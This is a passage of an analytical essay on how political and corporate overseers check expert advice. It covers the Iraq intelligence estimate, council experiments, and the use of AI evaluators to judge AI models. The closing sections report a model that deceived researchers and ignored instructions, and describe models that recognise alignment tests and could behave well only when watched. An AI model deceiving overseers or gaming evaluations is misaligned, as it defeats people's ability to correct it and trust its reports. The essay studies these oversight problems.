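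Destler's *Comment* (1972), published alongside George's article, argued that George had carefully defined the manager's role but paid very little attention to how its occupant would get the leverage to play it. A national security adviser can tell the defense secretary to let a junior official speak, but the defense secretary may not comply. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, on the point that choosing between conflicting advice means choosing between advisers. A president will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a proposal, and will listen more to whoever must carry out the decision than to a bystander. Destler added that even a president who hears every side may find that departments do not carry out the order, as Frederick the Great found with serfdom.

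A manager can work on ill-matched resources, but agreement among the advisers is harder to deal with. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four issues from Jimmy Carter's first two years, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. Carter's arrangements came close to George's design, but they did not produce several options when the advisers held similar views. Moens thought the manager should then break George's rule against joining the argument, as long as this did not become a habit. He also advised presidents to appoint people who disagree, since no procedure can draw out a view that none of the advisers holds.

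*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review that George co-wrote thirty years later, found that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors. It also found that presidents had applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate.

### Rival panels and appointed sceptics

Leaders can guarantee disagreement by appointing people who already disagree. In 1976 critics on the president's intelligence advisory board complained that the CIA underrated the Soviet Union, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders, who became known as Team B, examine the same evidence as its analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the best-known panel, on Soviet objectives, which included people chosen because they already took a darker view than the CIA did.

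Pipes's panel reported a darker view. It reasonably criticised CIA analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new kind of system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one in secret. When the two sides met, veterans such as Paul Nitze overwhelmed the CIA's younger analysts, so the exercise did not meet George's condition that the sides have comparable resources. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one part of the range of opinion.

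Bush could still have learned from Team B's arguments, but not from its verdict, which anyone who knew the members could have predicted. If he had wanted to find out whether the CIA was too optimistic, he could have picked experts without first asking their views, or added a panel of people who considered the CIA too alarmist.

Assigning someone to object avoids that kind of selection, since the person need not believe the objection. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), groups of business students worked on a company's strategy. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. A president who judged the two procedures by how the meetings felt would probably choose consensus, despite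 its weaker recommendations.

Real dissenters seem to do more good than appointed ones. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more and better ideas in others than several versions of an assigned devil's advocate did. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of employees and managers an investment decision and let them choose what further information to read. Groups tended to pick articles that supported their first choice, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. One likely reason is that listeners can discount a speaker who is only doing a job. Both studies used small groups working for an hour or two on invented cases, so they show more about how people in general react to dissent than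 about how a cabinet would.

Experience in Washington is consistent with the experiments. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, and colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. Alexander George cites a former official's account of how such dissenters became "domesticated", meaning that everyone listened politely and carried on as before. Vice President Hubert Humphrey objected to bombing North Vietnam and was reportedly shut out of the inner councils for months, while Ball was still included because the others no longer saw his objections as a threat.

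### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Intelligence agencies have their own version of multiple advocacy. A National Intelligence Estimate presents the agencies' joint assessment, and an agency that disagrees can write a dissent into the text. In September 2002, when Congress was about to vote on war with Iraq, no such estimate existed on Iraq's weapons, so members of the Senate's intelligence committee asked for one.

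The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the timetable for the estimate, which was requested on 9 September. Officials circulated a draft on the 23rd, met for a day on the 25th, sent out a second draft on the 26th, and approved and printed the estimate on 1 October. Such documents typically take three to six months. The drafters borrowed much of the text from earlier papers and skipped the usual panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", which may be right, but he could not have known that without asking them.

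Work on the estimate could have started earlier. According to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, the Senate committee's chairman had written in July to ask for an estimate that would cover Iraq's weapons among other things. The CIA's congressional office did not pass the letter to the officers who handled weapons.

In interviews for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts complained that the estimate had been rushed. One from the Department of Energy regretted losing the usual months of meetings, with "a little bit of blood on the floor" and good scientific debate. But most of them thought more time would have changed the wording but not the main judgments, and the committee agreed. It thought the agencies had overstated what their evidence supported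 and had presented analysts' judgments as known facts.

The estimate ran to more than 90 pages, with a five-page summary of key judgments at the front. The summary stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst told the committee that it would have been more accurate to begin the sentence with "we assess". The body contained more doubt. On page 13 the drafters admitted that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War of 1991. The WMD Commission noted that they had already written twice before that page that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

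The public received a third version, a white paper that officials had begun separately in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* set passages from the two documents side by side.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
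| Drones | Air Force footnote disputing that they were probably for germ warfare | No footnote |
| Biological attack | By bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert agents | The same, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Officials told the committee they had removed phrases such as "we judge" for stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. Nobody could say who had added the words about the homeland.

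### Where the dissents went

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear section and wrote its objections in text boxes, one of which appeared with the key judgments, so a reader of the five pages could learn that State disagreed. The estimate also contained a claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa, which State's analysts called "highly dubious". Their objection to that claim was in a box beside the nuclear discussion until staff laying out the document moved the material on some aluminium tubes to an annex. The staff split the box and moved the uranium objection with the tube material, which put it about 60 pages from the claim it disputed. State's analysts had a chance to review the new layout and did not notice. The committee concluded in its *Niger Conclusions* that the separation was an accident, due partly to speed.

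The nuclear case centred on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been buying. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, believed they were not. The State Department agreed with the experts, partly because Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes and had taken unusually little trouble to hide the purchases, according to passages collected by the Carnegie Endowment. After the war, inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

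The drafters nevertheless wrote that most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and counted both the CIA and Energy among them, though the two had incompatible reasons. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes, while Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but thought Iraq's other activity was sufficient. A senator who accepted Energy's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have concluded that the evidence did not show a nuclear programme. Readers could not see this from the phrase "most agencies", which also gave every agency equal weight on a question that one of them understood far better than the rest.

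Dissents also could not correct shared mistakes. Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. Many of the people who agreed on the text did not know how much of it depended on him. Similarly, a series of short articles on one subject in the president's daily intelligence briefing looked like mounting confirmation even when they all drew on the same source. Rival AI evaluators that share a flaw could mislead an overseer in the same way.

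The WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments, though some analysts sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. In a 2004 survey, 17% of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure was 23% across the agency's analytical staff, so the Iraq analysts may not have worked in an especially bad environment.

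### How many members read it

Copies of the estimate sat in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. Congressional aides responsible for the documents said that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond the summary, according to a 2004 press report summarised by OODA Loop (2004). The number is disputed. In a later survey, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators, less than a quarter of the Senate, claimed to have read the full estimate. The intelligence committee's spokeswoman denied that any record of readers existed, and a former committee aide was certain that the true number was below ten. Senators asked about this after a disastrous war had reason to remember reading the estimate, so the survey probably overstates the number.

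The senators who did not read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that they had been briefed instead. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had heard "from them straight", meaning from senior officials, who were asking for his vote. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* recounts that Bob Graham, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the whole document and voted against the war, citing the dissents in it. The resolution passed the Senate by 77 votes to 23.

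There is only weak evidence that reading the 90-page estimate would have prevented the war. Joe Biden read it, by his own account, and voted for the resolution. Pat Roberts read it and was convinced that Iraq had the weapons. Russ Feingold was unconvinced after the briefings. A careful reader would have found the dispute over the nuclear programme but nothing about Curveball's unreliability.

Congress did reasonably well on some of the four tests. It had asked the question itself, and any member could vote no, at some political risk. It did badly at noticing a bad answer, even though the estimate included signed objections from the dissenting experts, which ministers rarely get. The right of inquiry worked better, but the Senate committee did not report until July 2004, more than a year after the war began. Its staff had spent a year reading more than 30,000 pages and interviewing over 200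 people, and established in detail which claims the evidence did not support.

### A thousand targets in a day

Senators had ten days between the estimate and the vote. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders had to approve strikes much faster. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

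One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

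The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. It is not publicly established whether software or a person proposed the school as a target, or how long anyone looked at the file. The three explanations in the press point to different faults. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful human reviewer with no AI could have made the same mistake. If somebody raised a warning and others ignored it, the information was available and people mishandled it.

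The 86 seconds is an average interval between targets, not the time anyone spent on each one. Planners choose many targets before a war starts, and several officers can work at once. Ten reviewers working around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target, roughly what the Australian judges thought too short for cancelling one man's visa. But a reviewer with a doubt often needs something from someone else, such as a new photograph. If that takes an hour, about 42 more targets come up in the meantime.

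Checking a random sample would not help much either, because it would catch only a few of the mistakes, as with the farm loans. Commanders need signs that show which targets to re-examine, such as the age of the latest image or a building's presence on a list of schools. If the same system supplies both the targets and these signs, a gap in its data affects both.

An officer may formally reject any target on a list, however long the list is, but a long list makes refusing harder. Approving a target takes a moment and needs no explanation, while questioning one takes time from all the others and, in a war, may let a real threat escape. An officer in that position will probably still stop an obvious mistake, but may not notice that a building an old file lists as military is a school.

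## Field and survey experiments on politicians who depend on officials

Researchers can't rerun the Senate's Iraq vote of October 2002 with the doubts on page 13 moved to the front, but they can do something similar on a smaller scale. They give different politicians different versions of the same proposal, or give some local governments a new way to oversee officials and others nothing. Because chance decides who gets which, later differences between the groups probably come from the treatment rather than from who received it.

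### What the wording of a proposal can do

Most such experiments use local politicians, because there are enough of them. Denmark has 179 members of parliament but 2,445 city councillors, who run schools and elderly care and control about half of public spending. In *Let's look at the facts*, Christensen (2018) reports three experiments conducted with Jens Blom-Hansen, Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew. Nearly 6,000 councillors took part: 1,025 in Denmark, 2,257 in Flanders, 1,756 in Italy and 884 in the United States. They read short proposals on matters their own councils decide and rated their agreement on a five-point scale.

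| Proposal | One group also read | Another group also read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer staffed library hours | 60% of citizens in a neighbouring municipality were satisfied with a similar change | 40% were dissatisfied with it | More support after the first wording in every country |
| Better elderly care | An appealing title | A reminder that other areas would get less priority and some groups might protest | A gap of about 0.5 to 0.8 points |
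| Outsourcing technical services | A left-wing think tank favours such policies | A right-wing think tank favours them | No consistent effect |

The American versions of the first two proposals concerned police station hours and public parks. In each experiment, a third group read the proposal with nothing added, and in the first two experiments its support was between that of the other two groups. A gap of 0.5 to 0.8 is half to four fifths of the step between adjacent answers, a large effect for a title or a sentence that changed neither the proposal's content nor its price.

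The library result is the clearer sign of a mistake, because 60% satisfied and 40% dissatisfied describe the same survey. The elderly care result is harder to judge. Money spent on one service has to come from somewhere, so a councillor who supports the plan less after the reminder may be judging it better. A council should worry about the version with the attractive title and no reminder, and an official usually decides whether to include the reminder.

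Councillors did not simply follow the think tank that shared their politics. Right-leaning Americans became more favourable to outsourcing when they learned that a left-wing think tank supported it. But think tanks are outside the council, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight a paper gains by coming from the council's own staff.

The officials who write the briefs have similar weaknesses. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department, and found that describing outcomes as losses or gains changed the staff's decisions. The staff's political leanings also led them to favour evidence that confirmed what they already believed. An official may therefore slant a brief without knowing it.

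### Facts that councillors resist

Politicians with strong opinions are harder to steer. In another of Christensen's experiments, Danish councillors saw how many users were satisfied with two providers of elderly care. The first had 83 satisfied and 17 dissatisfied users, and the second had 127 and 43. The second had more satisfied users, but the first had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against about 75%. When the providers were called A and B, most councillors correctly picked the first. When they were labelled "municipal" and "private", councillors were much more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their views on privatisation. Ordinary Danes showed much the same bias.

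Christensen expected more evidence to help councillors compare two rehabilitation centres. But those who compared them on five kinds of treatment relied more on their political views than those who compared them on one, although the same centre did better on every measure. Christensen suspects overload, since five comparisons needed five calculations.

When Christensen asked some councillors to justify their choice of provider in writing, their views affected their answers more. Among ordinary citizens, the same request seemed to reduce the bias, though only weakly. The increase appeared among experienced councillors but not newly elected ones, so the experienced councillors may have learned on the job to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend a position. In a separate test, councillors who expected to justify themselves spent longer on the information they opened but did not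 open more of it.

The Australian judges who timed ministers would have counted that extra time in the councillors' favour. These findings are weak evidence against duties to read and give reasons, because the experiment that timed councillors did not measure bias, and a court can punish bad reasons, but politicians face no such penalty in a survey. Still, the findings suggest that a longer file and a signed statement of reasons could leave a politician with firm views no better informed.

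Together, the experiments suggest that officials have the most influence over matters on which the politician has no strong view. An official can do a good deal to win support for a library timetable by presenting a well-chosen percentage, but may fail to convince a believer in privatisation that the municipal home is better, even with a correct table.

Many politicians do not open information they are offered. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (2024) describes an email to more than 6,000 Danish candidates that offered each a tailored report and highlighted, at random, one of four kinds of information. Candidates opened the report most often when the email highlighted statistics on the problem (26.9%) or public opinion (26.5%). Roughly three quarters passed up a report prepared for them, though candidates have less reason than office-holders to read one, and this one came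 from researchers.

### Uganda: councillors who learned to ask

Uganda's subcounty councils oversee officials who build latrines, classrooms and roads. In one survey, councillors had about ten years of schooling and the officials had 17. When councillors listed likely causes of disagreement with officials, a lack of openness about money was the most common, making up a third of all answers. Picot notes in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the political scientist Pia Raffler, that these politicians often have limited control over the officials they are supposed to oversee.

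*Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* (Raffler 2022) reports an experiment run with the Ugandan government in 260 local governments. In 150 of them, councillors attended workshops and received the finance ministry's figures on the money sent to their area and how officials had reported spending it. The other 110 got neither. Councillors could compare the figures with the account of the subcounty chief, the senior local official. Opposition councillors told interviewers that they took the figures to schools, asked the headmaster how much had arrived, and asked for an explanation when the amounts did not match.

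The most useful part of the workshops may have been learning that councillors were allowed to ask questions. According to Raffler's *Online Appendices for Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, 59% of the answers about the workshops' most important lesson concerned councillors' rights and responsibilities, and 11% concerned the budget information.

The programme raised Raffler's index of six oversight measures by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Councillors asked for more documents and more kinds of documents, and obtained somewhat more of them. On average, they did not clearly make more visits that people at the schools and clinics could confirm, or impose more penalties on contractors.

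The programme's effect differed greatly between places, which the average doesn't show. Raffler called a subcounty aligned if its chairperson and the district's both belonged to the National Resistance Movement, which has governed Uganda since 1986. Of the 260 subcounties, 178 were aligned. The table gives the programme's effect on the index.

| | Aligned subcounties | Other subcounties |
|---|---|---|
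| Ruling-party councillors | 0.014 | 0.214 |
| Opposition and independent councillors | −0.005 | 0.342 |

A councillor's own party mattered less than which party ran the area. Opposition councillors in ruling-party areas did no more than before, while ruling-party councillors elsewhere did a good deal more. Raffler attributes this to politicians in ruling-party areas being afraid of uncovering mismanagement. Councillors there expected worse consequences for a colleague who spoke up about misallocated funds, including obstacles in the next campaign and fewer government programmes for the colleague's parish. They could now notice a bad answer but feared the consequences of saying so.

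Raffler also tried to create some competition by inviting councillors' electoral rivals and outspoken local citizens to the workshops in some subcounties. An average of seven attended, and inviting them made no difference. Councillors considered them powerless, which is understandable given that 38% of councillors had won unopposed.

The evidence that services improved is weaker than the evidence that oversight increased. Raffler reports better projects where the leadership was not aligned. The gain there was 0.44 across all projects with the standard statistical adjustments for differences between areas, but −0.18 without them, which is not distinguishable from zero. The increase in oversight appears with or without the adjustments. The split by alignment also needs some caution. Raffler had planned to compare areas by how much competition councillors perceived. She added alignment after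 an eight-month survey suggested that party dominance mattered more, though before analysing the 22-month surveys. Alignment was also not randomly assigned, and the areas that were not aligned had better-educated populations. The programme probably did get some councillors to ask harder questions, but it is unclear whether it improved services.

### Ghana: control over officials and its uses

The Ugandan councillors had too little power over officials. In Ghana, the president appoints a chief executive for each district. The chief executive chairs the board that awards local building contracts, and can often get officials moved elsewhere. Brierley (2020) argues in *Unprincipled Principals* that such control over officials can increase corruption when politicians need campaign money and face few constraints.

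In *Procurement mismanagement and the politicisation of bureaucratic transfers in Ghana*, Brierley (2018) surveyed 864 officials in 80 randomly chosen local governments and asked whether contracts went to firms likely to pass part of the money to the ruling party's campaign. Each official privately rolled a die that determined whether to answer honestly or give a fixed answer, so a "yes" incriminated nobody. Of the officials who thought the chief executive had no influence on transfers, 34.3% answered yes, compared with 48.4% of those who saw some influence and 49.8% of those who saw a lot.

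This is a correlation, and only 70 officials were in the group that saw no influence. An official who thinks the whole district is corrupt may both report corrupt contracts and assume that the chief executive controls transfers. But interviews and a list experiment support the explanation that officials fear being moved. In a list experiment, researchers ask people only how many statements on a list are true. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates how many people would say that statement is true. Brierley found with this method that politicians threaten to transfer officials who do not comply. "You crawl back into your shell," said one civil servant, describing how such a move affects an officer's reputation.

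A chief executive like this is in charge by any of the four tests. He or she can decide which firm should win, will hear if an official objects, and can replace that official. Weber's problem has been solved in the sense that the politician prevails over the expert, but the public is worse off. Evidence that politicians control officials more tightly is therefore not by itself evidence of better government. A British permanent secretary who objects to a payment can ask for a ministerial direction, whereas a Ghanaian official who insists on the tender rules may be transferred to another district.

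In the two African studies, more political control helped in parts of Uganda and seems to have hurt in Ghana. The difference probably depends on whether somebody else can catch a politician who abuses it. Brierley recommended that chief executives no longer chair the tender board and that officials be posted for fixed terms, so that officials could refuse an improper order. Neither change would reduce politicians' right to set policy.

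### When the adviser is a program

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands used algorithmic advice in public decisions. Participants judged cases about teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers tested whether people automatically deferred to the algorithm even when other evidence contradicted it, and whether they followed advice mainly when it matched a stereotype.

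In the first study, 605 people followed the algorithm about as much as they followed the human. In the second, 904 people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

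The technology in these experiments is now out of date. The algorithm produced only a prediction, whereas a language model can also give reasons, answer objections and adapt its argument to the reader. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a minister's situation. About 300 American Republicans and Democrats played a mayor dividing money among public services, and discussed the budget with a chatbot before settling it. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to favour the left or the right, and budgets moved in the chatbot's direction, even among people from the opposing party. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. This chatbot is also several generations old, and the participants were members of the public who did not have to defend their budgets afterwards.

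People seem to notice a loss of control more easily when somebody describes it to them, as the British respondents of Wuttke and colleagues did when they read about AI in public services. But someone who has just settled a budget after a helpful conversation has no obvious reason to feel that anyone else decided it. Surveying officials about how much control they feel they have is therefore a poor way to find out whether an AI adviser is steering them.

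### What a vignette leaves out

Most of these experiments rely on vignettes, short invented cases read and judged in a few minutes. Christensen acknowledges that the information was fictional and the setting artificial. The councillors could not call the library, ask the finance office for another option or hear an opponent point out that four in ten users were dissatisfied. In a real council, somebody in the opposition has a motive to point this out, so one-sided wording probably has less effect there than in the survey. Only about 40% of Danish councillors answered, and the busiest, who depend most on summaries, may be among those who did not.

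The experiments also don't test officials' power to choose which questions politicians consider, the influence that worried Crossman and Weber most. The researchers chose which proposals the councillors saw, so the results show only how much councillors react to the wording of a question. Testing the effect of a brief that omits the cheapest option would require an experiment in which some councillors received the full list of options and others received the list without that option.

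Time might change the results in either direction. An official who writes for the same councillor for four years learns which titles work, whereas the researchers had only one attempt. But the councillor also learns which official always finds a satisfied neighbour. Raffler's study avoids much of this difficulty because it followed councillors in their real jobs, with real money, for almost two years. But it needed a finance ministry willing to publish its own figures and approve every design decision. Governments that want to keep their officials' accounts private are unlikely to agree to such an experiment.

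## AI companies that judge their models with the help of AI evaluators

Companies that build AI models must decide which of a model's answers are good throughout training, and whether to release the model at the end. Their staff can't read everything the model produces, and some of it is too hard for them to check. So they have other AI models evaluate it first, and base their own judgments largely on those evaluations.

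### From a model's work to a human verdict

Suppose a company gives a new model 2,000 long tasks to find out whether it deceives people. Each task leaves a log of several hundred pages. A second model, the evaluator, reads all the logs, scores each from 0 to 10 for signs of deception, and flags the 30 that score 7 or more. It writes a paragraph about each flagged log and a two-page summary. A researcher reads the summary, opens ten of the flagged logs and agrees that eight show deception. The researcher reports that the model was deceptive in about 1.2% of tasks, and managers compare this figure with the company's limit when deciding whether to release the model.

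The evaluator had shaped that figure before the researcher read anything. The researcher may have written its instructions, but its training affected what it counted as deception in borderline cases. Because of the cut-off at 7, nobody would read the other 1,970 logs. The paragraphs steered the researcher towards certain passages in the ten logs. The researcher's own check could reveal only false alarms. If the evaluator missed half of the deceptive logs, the true rate was 2.4%, and nothing in the summary would show it. Even if the researcher also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged logs, there would be a better than even chance that none of the missed ones was among them.

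During training, companies use the same arrangement many times over. Staff pick the better of two answers, often with a critique of each beside it. The company then trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the reward model scores millions of answers that nobody reads. If the critiques influenced the staff's choices, that influence carries over to the reward model and to the model it trains.

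Reading more of the output helps little once there is more of it than people can read. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives the example of software changes that rest on outdated information about a project. If each change relies on five facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, about 23% of changes rest on at least one outdated fact. In this example, reviewers can read 100 changes a week and notice the problem in 80% of the affected changes they read.

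| Changes a week | Resting on outdated facts | Caught by reviewers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| 200 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| 400 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

In this illustrative example, output rises fourfold but missed problems rise sixteenfold, because the reviewers still catch only 18 a week. An outdated fact doesn't always make a change wrong. A company could also limit its agents' output to what its staff can read, but it would lose most of the speed it wanted from them.

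Greater accuracy doesn't always reduce the number of harmful mistakes, because AI can also increase the amount of work to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very harmful, gives the example of a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Human inspectors are also disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so checking a very accurate system can take more effort per mistake found. The agency could have another AI do the checking, but *Flow-by-Flow* notes that someone accountable for the result must then verify the checker, and that person's time is also limited.

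A good evaluator that corrects a model's work can also hide how bad the model is. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In one example, a model gets 67% of its work right and the corrector catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of what reaches the user is right. If the model's own accuracy then falls to 50%, the user still sees 85%. A manager who gives the model more independence because the delivered work is good is crediting it with the corrector's work. Azevedo's remedy is to record the uncorrected results separately and base trust on those. This is easy to do, but an evaluator usually scores the uncorrected results too.

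### How people judge with AI help

How much an AI evaluator helps a human judge depends a good deal on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with different versions of an AI fact-checking assistant. One version showed only the evidence the assistant had found, alongside search results. When the AI's own verdict was right, raters using this version were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not hurt their accuracy. Other versions led raters to over-rely on the AI. Those versions helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and brought no overall gain.

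The model's stated confidence was 62% or less on all those claims. The researchers envisioned the AI settling the cases it is confident about while people judge the rest. That is sensible if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, but people would never see the mistakes it made confidently.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, and showed them the model's top two answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it wasn't, so they were only modestly able to tell good advice from bad. This is a better result than Shi and colleagues found, since their raters did clearly worse with help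 when the AI was wrong. But an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and neither experiment found that the help made people significantly better at it.

People who report illegal posts under the European Union's Digital Services Act have to say which legal provision a post breaks. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI tool for this task. The conventional tool gives an answer and explains it, while "evaluative AI" sets out the considerations for and against possible answers and leaves the choice to the user. When the AI had made an error, people using evaluative AI chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than people using the conventional tool. This result does not show how either group compared with people working unaided.

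The clearest positive result comes from court paperwork. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a judge can rule for the creditor without a trial, provided the documents meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers whose assistant cited the relevant documents were 5.3 points more accurate than reviewers without it, and between 24% and 34% faster. They raised fewer false objections, and there was no evidence that they overlooked more real ones. The task suits this kind of help because the requirements are known in advance and a reviewer who doubts a citation can check the document.

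In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In 2022 OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024 it trained a critic that found more bugs planted in code than human reviewers did, though the critic also reported bugs that weren't there. In a 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges who heard a debate were right 84% of the time, against 74% for judges who heard a single consultant arguing for one answer. In a 2024 study with AI debaters, people who heard a debate were right 88% of the time, against 60% for people who heard no arguments. The judges couldn't read the story the questions were about, but the debaters could quote from it and the judges knew which quotations were genuine, so this was again a setting in which people could check part of what they heard.

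These experiments all had an answer key so that the researchers could score the participants, but a company that wants to know whether a new model is deceptive has none, and often has no document that would settle the question.

### An operator whose agents wrote and reviewed the code

Accurate judgement is only part of control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the power to do so.

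*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a small project in which one person kept that power. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, used AI agents to build a platform that handled notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written the code or usefully read it.

The agent began each session by rereading a rulebook and a list of unfinished work. The operator described a feature and approved or changed the agent's plan, and the agent then wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the code, and the operator tried the result on a private copy of the system. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patient data. For hard decisions, she sent the same brief to models from several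 companies, and each model answered without seeing the others' replies.

She kept authority over permanent changes. The agents could propose code, findings and even new rules for the rulebook, but she decided which to adopt. By the four tests she was better placed than many ministers, since she set the question, could get another answer and could refuse by withholding approval. She had more trouble noticing a bad answer. She could see whether a scheduling page worked, but she depended on monitors the agents had built to check whether last night's backup was usable.

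Some of those monitors failed without alerting anyone. Several confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 12 of 100 checks stopped running and 86 of the other 88 passed, it would show 98%. In the most disruptive case, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and kept trying to repair it.

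The operator became suspicious of reassuring results and had the agents recreate old failures to see whether the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. By the end, her accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla took from published security standards. This was one project, and the operator helped to describe it, so she may have remembered it too favorably. No one measured whether her method reduced defects. But she needed no expertise in code to ask whether a check had run, what it had covered and what it was allowed to do next.

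How much control engineers keep at a large company is less clear. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. So the agents can't yet do most of the work alone, but the figure doesn't show whether the engineers would have noticed a bad change, because an engineer can steer an agent by telling it to try again without reading every line.

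### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disregarded instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

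The evidence therefore came from inside the company, and a senior employee publicly stood behind it. Outsiders do not know how many of the test logs people read and how many a grading model read. This matters less than it would have if OpenAI had released the model, because an evaluator that missed problems would not have produced this result.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A company that had nothing else to release, or whose rival was about to overtake it, would find it harder to hold a model back. The case also shows only that OpenAI's tests can detect the kind of deception this model showed. Recent models increasingly recognise alignment tests, often because the setting looks fake,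 and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would have received a much better report.

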